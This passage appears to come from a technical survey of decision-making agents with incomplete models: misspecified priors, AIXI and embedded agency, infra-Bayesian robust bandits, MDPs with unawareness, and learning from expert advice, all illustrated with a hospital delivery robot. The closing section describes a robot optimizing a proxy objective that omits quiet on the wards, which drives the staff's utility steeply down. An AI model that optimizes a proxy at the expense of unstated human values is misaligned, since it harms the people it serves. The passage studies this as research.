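$$D(g \,\|\, p) = \sum_y g(y) \log \frac{g(y)}{p(y)}$$

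With natural logarithms, the divergence from the fair coin is 0.087 for the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.223 for the 0.8 hypothesis. The log odds therefore move toward the 0.3 hypothesis by an average of 0.136 per toss, the difference between the two divergences. Over 100 tosses the average shift is 13.6, which multiplies the odds by $e^{13.6}$, or about 800,000.

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Jewson contrasts this with a poor choice of prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. More data generally can't reduce the effect of a misspecified model.

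The closest hypothesis may also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a ticket costs 4.5 and pays 10 if a coin lands heads. If the coin is fair, buying the ticket makes an average profit of 0.5. An agent that believes the probability of heads is 0.3 expects to lose 1.5 and refuses the ticket, whereas one that believed it was 0.8 would buy it, even though 0.8 predicts the coin less well. Some of the methods Jewson reviews address this by replacing the usual measure of fit with a loss function suited to the task, such as the number of misclassified cases. The agent then looks for a hypothesis that is useful for that task, which may not be the one with the smallest divergence.

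Misspecification can also make an agent too confident. Suppose the robot makes ten trips each morning, and corridor A is either clear or blocked for the whole morning. The robot's model treats every trip as independent. After 1,000 trips with corridor A clear on 90% of them, the robot calculates a standard error of 0.0095 for that share. But those trips cover only 100 independent mornings, so the standard error should be 0.03. The robot's 95% intervals will contain the true share less than half the time.

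A common remedy is to raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power $w$, the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule. With $w = 0.1$, the robot treats 1,000 trips as if they were 100, which is exactly right here. But a low learning rate doesn't add the missing hypothesis. With the same $w$, the 100 coin tosses multiply the odds for 0.3 by 3.9 instead of 800,000, and the agent still grows more confident in 0.3 as the tosses continue.

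Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure in linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. Their model assumed that the noise in the data was equally large everywhere, but in their simulated data it varied. As the sample grew, the agent shifted its probability to models with more and more variables instead of settling down. The standard theorems about misspecified models did not apply to this ordinary regression model. They proposed learning the rate $w$ from the data. Their method tends to choose a low rate when the usual one performs badly, and they call its results on their data "quite encouraging".

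The designer could respond to the coin example by giving the agent a longer list of hypotheses. An agent that considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 will learn the bias of any ordinary coin. But if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, this agent will become increasingly certain that the coin is fair and will never learn to predict the tosses. The designer can add hypotheses about alternation, and then about longer patterns, but the list would have to be as long as AIXI's to include every computable pattern.

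### What an agent can compute

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can therefore only raise its estimate of $M(x)$ as more programs produce output, and it can't calculate how far the estimate is below the true value. Any real machine has to stop at some point, so its list of hypotheses leaves out the programs it hasn't reached.

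Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be informative even if nobody can run it. They object to AIXI because it defines rational behavior for an agent much larger than its world. They compare this agent to Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. Their contrasting character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. An exact model of that world would not fit in her head, because it would include a model of Emmy as big as she is. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of how someone in Emmy's position should reason and act *embedded agency*.

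A large world can have a short description, so even a small agent could have the true hypothesis on its list. But that isn't enough, because the agent can't apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis whose predictions it can't calculate. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. A robot with the correct equations for every molecule in the hospital would still not know whether the floor was wet.

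### Good predictions without good actions

The universal prior depends on which universal machine we use, because a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. For an agent that only predicts, a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of bits to its total prediction loss, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the choice of machine can make the prior *dogmatic*, so that it gives a very high probability to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, if the agent ever departs from a particular policy.

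Leike and colleagues show the effect in a game of matching pennies. Two players repeatedly choose a side of a coin. The first player gets 1 if the choices match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and neither knows the rules at the start. The first player always repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The second player therefore averages 1/3 per round, although it could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

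The second player may never try another policy. The reward is at most 1 per round, so if the player thinks that leaving its policy leads to hell with probability $q$, leaving is worth at most $1-q$. When $q$ is above 2/3, this is less than the 1/3 it gets from its current policy, so it stays. Its predictions are still excellent, and the true game always has positive probability. Realizability therefore doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian agent will learn to act well.

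*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, such an agent eventually performs about as well as one that knows the environment. But it learns to do so by trying actions that a cautious agent would avoid, including some that could make the hospital robot fall, and in some environments a single mistake does permanent damage.

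### Worlds that contain other agents

AIXI's hypotheses also leave out any world that contains a second AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. This is a case of the *grain of truth problem*, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. They proved that players in a repeated game learn to play near a *Nash equilibrium* (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone) if each player assigns the others' actual strategies a nonzero probability. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which of those strategies the others use.

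It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain the best response to any belief about their members. Leike and colleagues point out that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

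Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, and each robot wants corridor A to itself. If each robot predicts the other by running its program, neither prediction ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program asks the oracle whether another program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random. If a program asks which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random with equal odds, and the program gives each output half the time.

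Suppose corridor A is worth 7 to a robot that enters it alone and −20 to each robot if both enter, while corridor B is always worth 5. If each robot takes A with probability 2/27, the other expects 5 from either corridor, so both can predict each other correctly and neither has a reason to change.

Using such oracles, Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still list finding a general and natural set as an open problem, despite the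 progress with reflective oracles.

A robot couldn't use the solution in either case. The oracle is only *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce answers that eventually become as accurate as we like, but we can't know when they have done so. The agents also need unlimited computing power. The construction shows that agents of equal power can have true hypotheses about each other without contradiction, which earlier impossibility results had made doubtful.

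Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens without such a construction. They gave AIXI a single universal prior over both its actions and its observations, so that it treats its actions as part of the world. AIXI itself produces those actions but lies outside its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, as a result, this version can fail to learn even a world where each reward copies the last action. Their proof uses a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence. A standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 restores learning in worlds without chance.

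### What the universal prior doesn't contain

Even if we could run AIXI, its list of hypotheses would cover only part of the problem formulation. AIXI maximizes over actions that the designer has specified. Each program in the universal prior describes how the world responds to those actions, so adding more programs never adds an action. A robot that can only choose between two corridors may see a lift's doors open and learn that the lift exists, but still be unable to take it.

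The designer also supplies the reward. If it depends only on how quickly a vaccine arrives, AIXI will learn that reward perfectly and deliver warm vaccines promptly. It may even predict that the vaccines will be warm, but this won't affect its choices because warmth doesn't change the reward. The designer also chooses the sensors. A hidden condition such as a wet floor can enter AIXI's reasoning only through its effects on the robot's observations or reward.

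The reduction therefore works best for missing states and features. An ideal agent would not need anyone to list them, because some program among its hypotheses would already account for them. The reduction doesn't work for missing actions or a missing part of the objective.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

A designer can make each hypothesis less specific instead of adding more hypotheses to the list. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing this idea in 2020 as *infra-Bayesianism*. A hypothesis in their theory constrains some aspects of the world and leaves the rest open. Formally, it assigns each action a closed convex set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in the set, like the cautious robot that knew only a range for the probability of a clear corridor.

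The simplest version is a repeated choice. Kosoy calls it an imprecise bandit in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and later papers use the term *robust bandit*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which, $h^*$, is true. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action $x$.
2. An imaginary adversary chooses any distribution that $h^*$ allows for that action.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y$ drawn from this distribution and receives the reward $r(x,y)$.

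The best reward per round that someone who knew $h^*$ could guarantee is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

The learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is $TV^*$ minus its expected total reward.

Suppose the robot knows that corridor B gives a reward of 5 and has two hypotheses about corridor A, one that its average reward is at least 6 and another that it is at least −5. The true average is −3.14, so the second hypothesis is true even though nobody thought of the mop or the wet floors. Under that hypothesis, the highest average reward the robot can guarantee is 5, by taking corridor B, and a learner with low regret will eventually average close to 5 per trip.

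The drawback is a weaker standard of success. If corridor A yielded 5.8, only the second hypothesis would be true, and the robot could take B forever with no regret, even though A is better by 0.8. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less. "Anything could happen in corridor A" is certainly true, but a robot relying on it would just stay out of A.

Kosoy (2024) proved that for a large class of these problems, regret need only grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. At that rate, when the number of trips quadruples, the total regret doubles and the average shortfall per trip halves. Her proof left open whether a computer could learn efficiently in these problems. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for a special case in which actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating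 the action to the average outcome.

In the basic form of the method, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it has reason to consider possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case within this region and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so few are needed. The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true, because it doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the adversary never uses. This version has a regret of about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. The improved version ends a block as soon as there is strong enough evidence that the average outcome is outside the region, which reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 1,000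 instead of 10,000.

Small changes to the special case make the problem *NP-hard*, which means computer scientists know of no efficient method and expect that none exists. One such change is to have the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, instead of a ball. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where choosing the best action is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. This difficulty doesn't arise for the robot with two corridors, because an older algorithm works well when there are few actions.

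A single repeated choice is also much simpler than a real delivery. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the regret bounds to a wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, but it does not address efficiency.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, because one of the partial hypotheses still has to be true. If the robot's only hypothesis were that corridor A yields at least 6, the guarantee would fail as it does for the coin. The designer also has to give the learner the actions, the possible outcomes and the reward function from the start. The true average of −3.14 counts as possible only because the designer allowed for rewards as low as −500, and the lift is still missing.

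### When the designer hasn't finished writing

Probability can also be extended to the formulation itself. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish two reasons why a designer may be uncertain about how the world works. She may not know the facts (*empirical uncertainty*), or she may not have spent the time to write down what she could, in principle, express in a programming language (*specification uncertainty*). Before she starts writing, she doesn't know which program she would end up with, so they give her a probability distribution over programs. They assume that she could state her own preferences given enough time, so her uncertainty about the reward function is entirely specification uncertainty.

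In Marklund and colleagues' example, the world is a grid of 48 × 48 squares. The reward is highest near one square and lowest near another, and each could be anywhere. Without further information, every square has an expected reward of zero. But people have already spent time improving the world, so its present state is probably near the best square. They calculate that leaving people to carry on without an AI agent is worth about 7.8, while a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences is worth 0. They measure how catastrophic an agent's performance is by how far its expected value falls from 7.8 toward 0.

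This works well when the designer hasn't filled in a number. Suppose she has listed the wet floor but hasn't decided how bad a fall is, and thinks that after reflection she would be equally likely to say −100 or −1,000. The average is −550, so corridor A is worth 6.86 − 11 = −4.14, and she can choose B without finishing the specification.

A designer who has never thought of wet floors may not have such a distribution. An outside analyst could supply one, and Marklund and colleagues allow the probabilities to belong to a third party. They deliberately don't treat the probabilities as the agent's beliefs, because those beliefs are part of the design they want to evaluate. The distribution is therefore a way to judge a robot before anyone builds it, but it doesn't give the robot a way to notice what its formulation lacks.

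Their model also fixes the sets of states and actions. Only the transition probabilities, the starting state and the reward function are uncertain, and the reward is a function of the listed states. If the states don't include a vaccine's temperature, no reward function in the distribution can penalize a warm vaccine. And because the fixed actions don't include taking the lift, no specification lets the robot take it.

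## Discovering actions the designer left out

A learning agent can correct many mistakes about corridor A, but none of the methods described so far lets it take a lift that its designer never listed as an action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to cover this problem. The agent's model allows for the possibility that some actions may be missing from its list, and the agent can spend time looking for them.

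### An action that finds other actions

A *Markov decision process with unawareness*, or MDPU, starts the agent off with only some of the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. It then adds two things:

- **An explore action**, $a_0$, which the agent can choose in any state. Exploring leaves the state as it was, but it may reveal a new action that the agent can use from then on.
- **A discovery probability**, $D(j,t)$. This is the chance that the $t$-th attempt to explore finds a new action, when $j$ actions remain to be found and the first $t-1$ attempts found nothing.

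Suppose the hospital's doors and lifts respond to radio codes, and the robot can transmit codes but doesn't know what they do. It explores by sending a code at random. If there are ten codes and one of them calls the lift, $D(1,t)$ is 0.1 on every attempt.

The discovery probability can also change as the search goes on. In Halpern and colleagues' example of looking for the power button on a new phone, each failure leaves less of the surface to check, so $D$ rises. When a mathematician looks for a proof, $D$ may fall. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to her growing belief that no proof exists. That doesn't quite fit their definition, because $D$ already assumes that $j$ actions remain to be found. A better explanation may be that she tries the easiest ideas first, so a long run of failures suggests that the proof is hard to find.

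### When the search succeeds

In their main example, the agent has one state and one known action. It knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action pays more, but it doesn't know what the action is. Let $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance of still having found nothing after $t$ attempts is

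$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right)=\left(\frac12\cdot\frac32\right)\left(\frac23\cdot\frac43\right)\cdots\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

Everything cancels except the first and last factors. The chance that the agent has not found the missing action is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to 1/2. If the known action is corridor B, worth 5, and the missing one is the lift, worth 9, no method can have an expected average above 7 per trip, even though the agent knows that a route worth 9 exists.

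With a constant $D$ of 0.1, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The table compares these two cases with one in between.

| $D(1,t)$ | Sum of $D(1,t)$ over $T$ attempts | Chance of finding nothing in 50 attempts | Attempts needed to reduce that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.1T$ | 0.005 | 44 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | Grows like $\ln T$ | 0.020 | 99 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | Never exceeds 0.645 | 0.510 | Impossible |

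The sum in the second column determines whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally. This means that for any margin $\epsilon$ and any probability below 1, it can learn a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible with that probability. Because $1-x \le e^{-x}$, the chance of finding nothing in $T$ attempts is at most

$$e^{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(1,t)}$$

If the sum grows without limit, this chance falls to zero and near-optimal behavior is possible. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, some chance of permanent failure remains. Halpern and colleagues prove that every algorithm then falls short of optimal by at least the same fixed amount in some world compatible with what the agent knows.

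The negative result requires at least two known states, at least one missing action, and a maximum reward higher than the agent can average with its known actions. It holds even if the agent knows every state, the number of actions, the highest possible reward, and everything about the actions it already has. The sum uses $D(1,t)$ even when many actions are missing, because some state may lack only one action and that action may be the best. With a single state, all $j$ missing actions belong to it, so the condition uses $D(j,t)$ instead.

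How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\ln T$, the agent can learn in *polynomial time*, meaning the time needed is bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the required reliability. If the sum grows only like $\ln(\ln T)$, the chance of failure falls roughly like $1/\ln T$, and reducing it to 1% takes something like $e^{100}$ attempts, a number with 44 digits.

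These results assume that having more missing actions never makes it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues show that they can fail without this assumption, using the example $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$. The chance of finding nothing in $t$ attempts is then $j/(t+j)$. After 990 attempts, this chance is 1% with 10 missing actions but 91% with 10,000. An agent that knows an upper limit on the number of actions can search for long enough, but one that doesn't know a limit can't learn to act near-optimally, even though the sum of $D(1,t)$ is infinite.

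### RMAX and URMAX

To find a near-optimal policy in an MDPU, Halpern and colleagues adapted RMAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. RMAX is designed for agents that know which actions they have but not what those actions do. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a deliberately optimistic model, in which every action in every state leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, forever.
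2. It calculates the best policy in this model and follows it for $T$ steps, where $T$ is long enough for a good policy's average reward to settle near its long-run value.
3. Once it has tried an action $K_1$ times in a state, it counts that pair of state and action as known. It replaces the optimistic entry for the pair with the rewards and frequencies it has observed.
4. It recalculates the best policy and continues until it knows every pair.

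The optimism makes the agent explore. If its policy rarely leads to an unknown pair, the model is accurate for nearly everything the agent does, and the policy must be close to the best available, because the alternatives looked no better even when the model overestimated them. Otherwise, the agent will probably try an unknown pair, and after a limited number of tries that pair becomes known.

URMAX treats exploring as one more action that seems at first to pay $R_{\max}$. The agent stops exploring in a state after $K_0$ attempts, where $K_0$ is the smallest number that satisfies

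$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0} D(1,t) \ge \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the chance of overall failure that the designer will accept. With one state and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is $\ln 80$, or 4.38. The sum reaches 4.38 after 44 attempts if $D$ is always 0.1, and after 121 if $D$ is $1/(t+1)$. If $D$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum never gets that high, however many attempts the agent makes. After $K_0$ attempts in a state, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent never explores there again.

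The agent may not know the number of states, the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ or $T$. URMAX starts with low guesses for all four and raises them round by round. If it finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it guessed, it ends the round early. After each completed round, it follows the best policy found so far for long enough that the next round of searching won't lower the average reward much. The agent eventually behaves near-optimally, but it never stops raising the guesses because it can't tell when they are high enough.

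The proof of the guarantee sets $K_1$, the number of trials of each action in each state, to at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$, where $N$ is the number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, $T$ is 1 and the margin $\epsilon$ is 1, the minimum is 64,000 trials of each action when there is one state. With the same values, the 800-state version of the hospital robot needs about 33 trillion trials of each action in each state.

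The guarantee also compares long-run averages, which a finite search doesn't affect. If each attempt to explore replaces a trip worth 5, the robot loses 220 over 44 attempts. A trip by the lift is worth 4 more than one by corridor B, so the robot would make up the loss in 55 trips. With 1,000 codes instead of ten, a full search takes 4,383 attempts, and the robot would need about 5,500 trips by the lift to make up the loss. A robot near the end of its working life might do better not to search. Halpern and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when it can't reach near-optimal behavior.

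### Why missing states seem easier

Halpern and colleagues concentrate on actions because they think unawareness of states "does not cause major problems". If a known action takes the agent to a new state, and the agent knows what it can do there, it can add the state to its model and continue with standard methods. RMAX already does this, so it doesn't need a full list of states at the start. Actions are different because an agent can't perform one it doesn't know about.

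This argument assumes that the agent can leave the new state. Suppose the robot has never tried a service door with a staircase behind it. If it goes through, it will fall to the bottom and stay there, with a reward of 0 on every later step. RMAX assumes that an untried door gives the maximum reward, so the robot goes through. It discovers a new state but can no longer use the information. If it had kept to corridor B, it would have averaged a reward of 5.

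By the theorem's standard, the trapped robot's behavior is still near-optimal. Halpern and colleagues define the value of a policy as its long-run average from the *worst* starting state. Every policy earns 0 when it starts at the bottom of the stairs, so the best possible value is also 0. The guarantee is informative only when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Exploring can't cause an irreversible mistake in this model, because $a_0$ always leaves the state unchanged, but in a real hospital, trying an unknown radio code might set off the sprinklers.

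The agent also has to recognize a new state when it reaches one. The hospital robot couldn't tell from its camera that a wet corridor was a new state. Missing states are easier to handle than missing actions if the agent can both recognize and leave them, but otherwise they can be just as serious.

### Where the discovery probabilities come from

URMAX needs $D$ as an input, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as the agent's subjective probability. If $D$ is set too high, the agent may stop too soon. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.1 but the true value is 0.01. URMAX still stops after 44 attempts, and the chance that it has missed the lift is 0.99⁴⁴, or 64%. The algorithm was supposed to keep that chance below 1.25%. The designer has to estimate how easy it is to find something she hasn't thought of, which is the same difficulty she had with the catch-all.

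They reply that $D$ is easy to obtain when the space the agent searches is finite and understood. For example, engineers can divide a helicopter's controls into a finite number of settings. If the agent tests combinations of settings at random, $D(1,t)$ is constant, so its sum grows in proportion to the number of attempts and the agent can learn in polynomial time. Similarly, a robot that recorded the radio codes it had tried would find the right one among 1,000 by the thousandth attempt.

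This reply is correct, but it makes the problem much more like ordinary uncertainty. Someone who can count the codes has already listed every possible action in a more basic vocabulary, and the agent only needs to find out which ones are useful. Halpern and colleagues say they have in mind a large space of potential actions, only a small part of which is useful. For a mathematician, or an agent that acts by writing, this space might be a set of English texts. But the basic vocabulary may not include any way to operate the lift. If the robot has no transmitter and the lift has a button, no sequence of wheel commands will take the robot upstairs.

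### A robot that learned to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016) applied the method to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot 45 cm tall with 20 joint motors. The robot started at the center of a circular arena with a radius of 5 meters, and its reward was the distance it gained from the center. Any reasonable way of reaching the edge counted as walking.

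Rong and colleagues let the robot vary six leg joints. An action was a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second. Two positions for each joint give 2⁶ = 64 postures and 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible actions. Three positions give about 282 billion actions. An action was useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. The robot began with a preprogrammed way of sitting down and had to discover its other actions, using URMAX to decide when to explore and what to do with the results.

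In two of the trials, the robot searched by testing actions at random. In a third, a human expert supplied hints in advance:

- directions of movement for certain joints that resembled human walking
- a preprogrammed way to stand up
- the information that the mirror image of a useful action is likely to be useful too

The expert also suggested ten positions for each ankle, because balance depends on the exact angle of the ankles.

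| Search method | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best average gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two positions per joint | 16.8 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Random, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| Expert's hints, ten ankle positions | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

Each row comes from a single 24-hour trial. Across the three trials, the robot found more than 15 gaits that took it to the edge without falling, and the best one walked backward. Rong and colleagues also tested two simpler methods for 24 hours. Random sequences of actions found no stable gait and got at most 34 cm from the center. Searching for useful actions and then repeating each one found one gait, which moved at 0.0058 meters per second. Rong and colleagues report a best speed for URMAX of 0.084 meters per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this robot, but their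 results also give the same number in meters per action. Each action lasts half a second, so at least one of the units must be wrong.

The effect of the hints is hard to judge. Each condition had only one trial, so the differences could partly be luck, and the trial with hints also used finer ankle positions. Rong and colleagues write that dividing the joints more finely led to more useful actions, but in their results the number of useful actions fell from 131 to 89 when they went from two positions to three, although the best gait improved. They also report that bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

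The trials were much too short for the theorem's guarantee to apply. With two positions per joint, the chance that an attempt finds one particular missing action is 1 in 16.8 million. The model has 130 states, so for $\delta = 0.05$, URMAX should explore about 155 million times in each state before giving up. At half a second per attempt, this would take about two and a half years per state in real time. The robot learned to walk because many different actions were useful and it needed only a few of them. The hospital robot needs the particular action that lets it use the only lift, so finding a different action wouldn't solve its problem.

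Rong and colleagues prove that a teacher can greatly reduce the search. If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of finding a missing action, no matter how many earlier attempts have failed, the time needed depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones.

### Advice that introduces new words

A person can also tell the agent directly about something it has missed. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) describe a farming agent that has learned which grain and fertilizer to use for barley. One year the crop is deformed. A neighbor explains that the cause is a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide protects against it. The agent had no variable for the fungus and no action for applying fungicide, and it probably would not have found either by planting more barley.

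Their agent learns from an expert while it works. In the hospital, with the porter as the expert, there are three ways this could happen:

- **A better action.** The robot takes corridor B, and the porter says that it would have been better to take the lift. The robot adds the lift to its actions.
- **Conflicting advice.** On Monday the porter says that corridor A would have been better than B, and on Tuesday he says the opposite. In the robot's vocabulary the two days were identical. It concludes that it lacks a variable and asks what was different, and the porter replies that on Tuesday the floor was wet.
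- **Unexplained rewards.** The robot records "clear" on two trips through corridor A, with a payoff of 10 on one and −500 on the other. It asks what else affects the payoff.

In the last two cases, the gap gives the agent a signal, which is an exception to the second premise of the argument that incompleteness is harder than uncertainty. The signal depends on the reward being a fixed function of the full state. If the reward also varied by chance, a robot with a complete list could get different rewards in the same state, so different rewards would not show that the list was incomplete.

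Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables, of which seven were actions, and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent started with one action variable and one outcome variable, and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial or a message from a simulated expert. The table gives the policy error, the average difference in expected reward between the best policy and the agent's. The columns show the problems where the learning agent did best and worst, averaged over 100 runs.

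| Agent | Error in its best problem | Error in its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 2 variables and adds more | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Keeps its original 2 variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Starts with all 21 variables | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Adding variables removed 82% of the unchanging agent's error in the first problem and 68% in the second. The gain in reward during learning was much smaller. In the first problem, the learning agent earned only 0.7% more total reward than the unchanging agent, which kept its two variables, so most of the benefit would come from later decisions.

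More frequent advice made the results worse. An expert with little tolerance for mistakes sent up to 15 times as many messages, and each message replaced a trial. In the first problem, the agent's total reward fell from about 70,000 to 49,000 and its final error rose to 0.51, although its policy improved faster at first.

### Advice over many steps

In the 2018 experiments, each decision was independent of the others. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to sequences of decisions. Its MDPs are *factored*, meaning a set of variables describes each state. A new yes-or-no variable therefore doubles the number of states.

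The agent has no record of a new variable's past values, so it discards its old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them about which variables affect which. Suppose the robot gave a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that blockages depend only on the time of day. With the settings that Innes and Lascarides used, hearing about wet floors would lower this to 0.72, and the robot would give 0.08 to the hypothesis that blockages depend on both the time and the floor. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same, as in reverse Bayesianism.

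The agent was tested on two standard problems. In the first, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The full problem has six variables and four actions, but the robot starts with only one variable, whether its owner has coffee, and one action, moving. In the second, an agent in a factory shapes, paints and connects parts. It starts with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions, and the full problem has 774,144 combinations of state and action. In both problems, the agent reached the best policy, and did so faster than a version that restarted its learning after each discovery.

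The expert's tolerance also determined what the coffee robot learned. When the expert accepted fairly large errors, the robot never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry added little to the reward and the expert saw no need to interrupt. This is consistent with Innes and Lascarides's theorem, which guarantees that the agent's error will settle at or below the level the expert tolerates, provided that the best policy always finishes the task and every variable affects the best action in some situation.

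Innes and Lascarides also consider an alternative to teaching the agent new words, Finale Doshi-Velez's *infinite partially observable Markov decision process* (2009), which allows an unlimited number of hidden states. They object that this model has no procedure for adding an unforeseen action. Its hidden states also don't correspond to anything with a name, so the agent could not use them to ask a person for help or explain its decisions.

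### What the expert must already know

The guarantee holds only if the expert knows the true MDP completely, never makes a mistake, and always cooperates. The expert must also know the best policy, because it decides when to speak by comparing the agent's rewards with that policy's rewards. But the expert doesn't need to know what the agent currently believes, and can reveal the missing items one at a time.

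Someone with all this knowledge could, in principle, have written the complete formulation at the start. Innes and colleagues reply that many human experts can't list everything they know but can point out what is relevant in a particular situation. This seems right about the porter, who might not think to mention the mop until he saw the robot heading for a wet floor. But the experiments don't test this claim, because the experts in them were programs that consulted the full model. The results show that an agent can build a good formulation from small pieces of correct advice. They don't show how well it would do with a porter who had never heard of the service lift or wrongly believed it was out of order. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

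The agent must also be able to use what the expert tells it. Innes and colleagues assume that once the expert has named a variable, the agent can observe it in every later trial, and they leave aside the problem of connecting new words to the world. They also assume that an agent never performs an unlisted action by accident, though they acknowledge that a real agent might lean on a button without knowing it exists.

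## Methods for acting safely when the formulation has gaps

The robot can fill some gaps by exploring or by asking the porter, but it has to keep delivering medicine in the meantime. The harm a gap does before somebody fills it depends partly on how well the agent optimizes, especially when the gap is in the objective. A more capable agent can find more ways to increase what the objective includes at the expense of what it leaves out.

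### What an omitted feature can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose objective names only some of the features that people value. People care about $L$ features, which the paper calls attributes, but the designer can give the robot an objective (the *proxy*) that depends on only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. The model has four main assumptions:

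- More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any named attribute is better by the proxy.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest feasible value, or without end if there is no highest value.

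Suppose the hospital staff care about the speed of deliveries, $x$, and quiet on the wards at night, $y$, but the designer specifies only speed. The robot can go faster only by making more noise, so $x + y \le 0$. The staff's utility is $-2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$, so extra speed or quiet matters less the more of it they already have.

| Speed (the robot's objective) | Quiet | Staff's utility |
|---|---|---|
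| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

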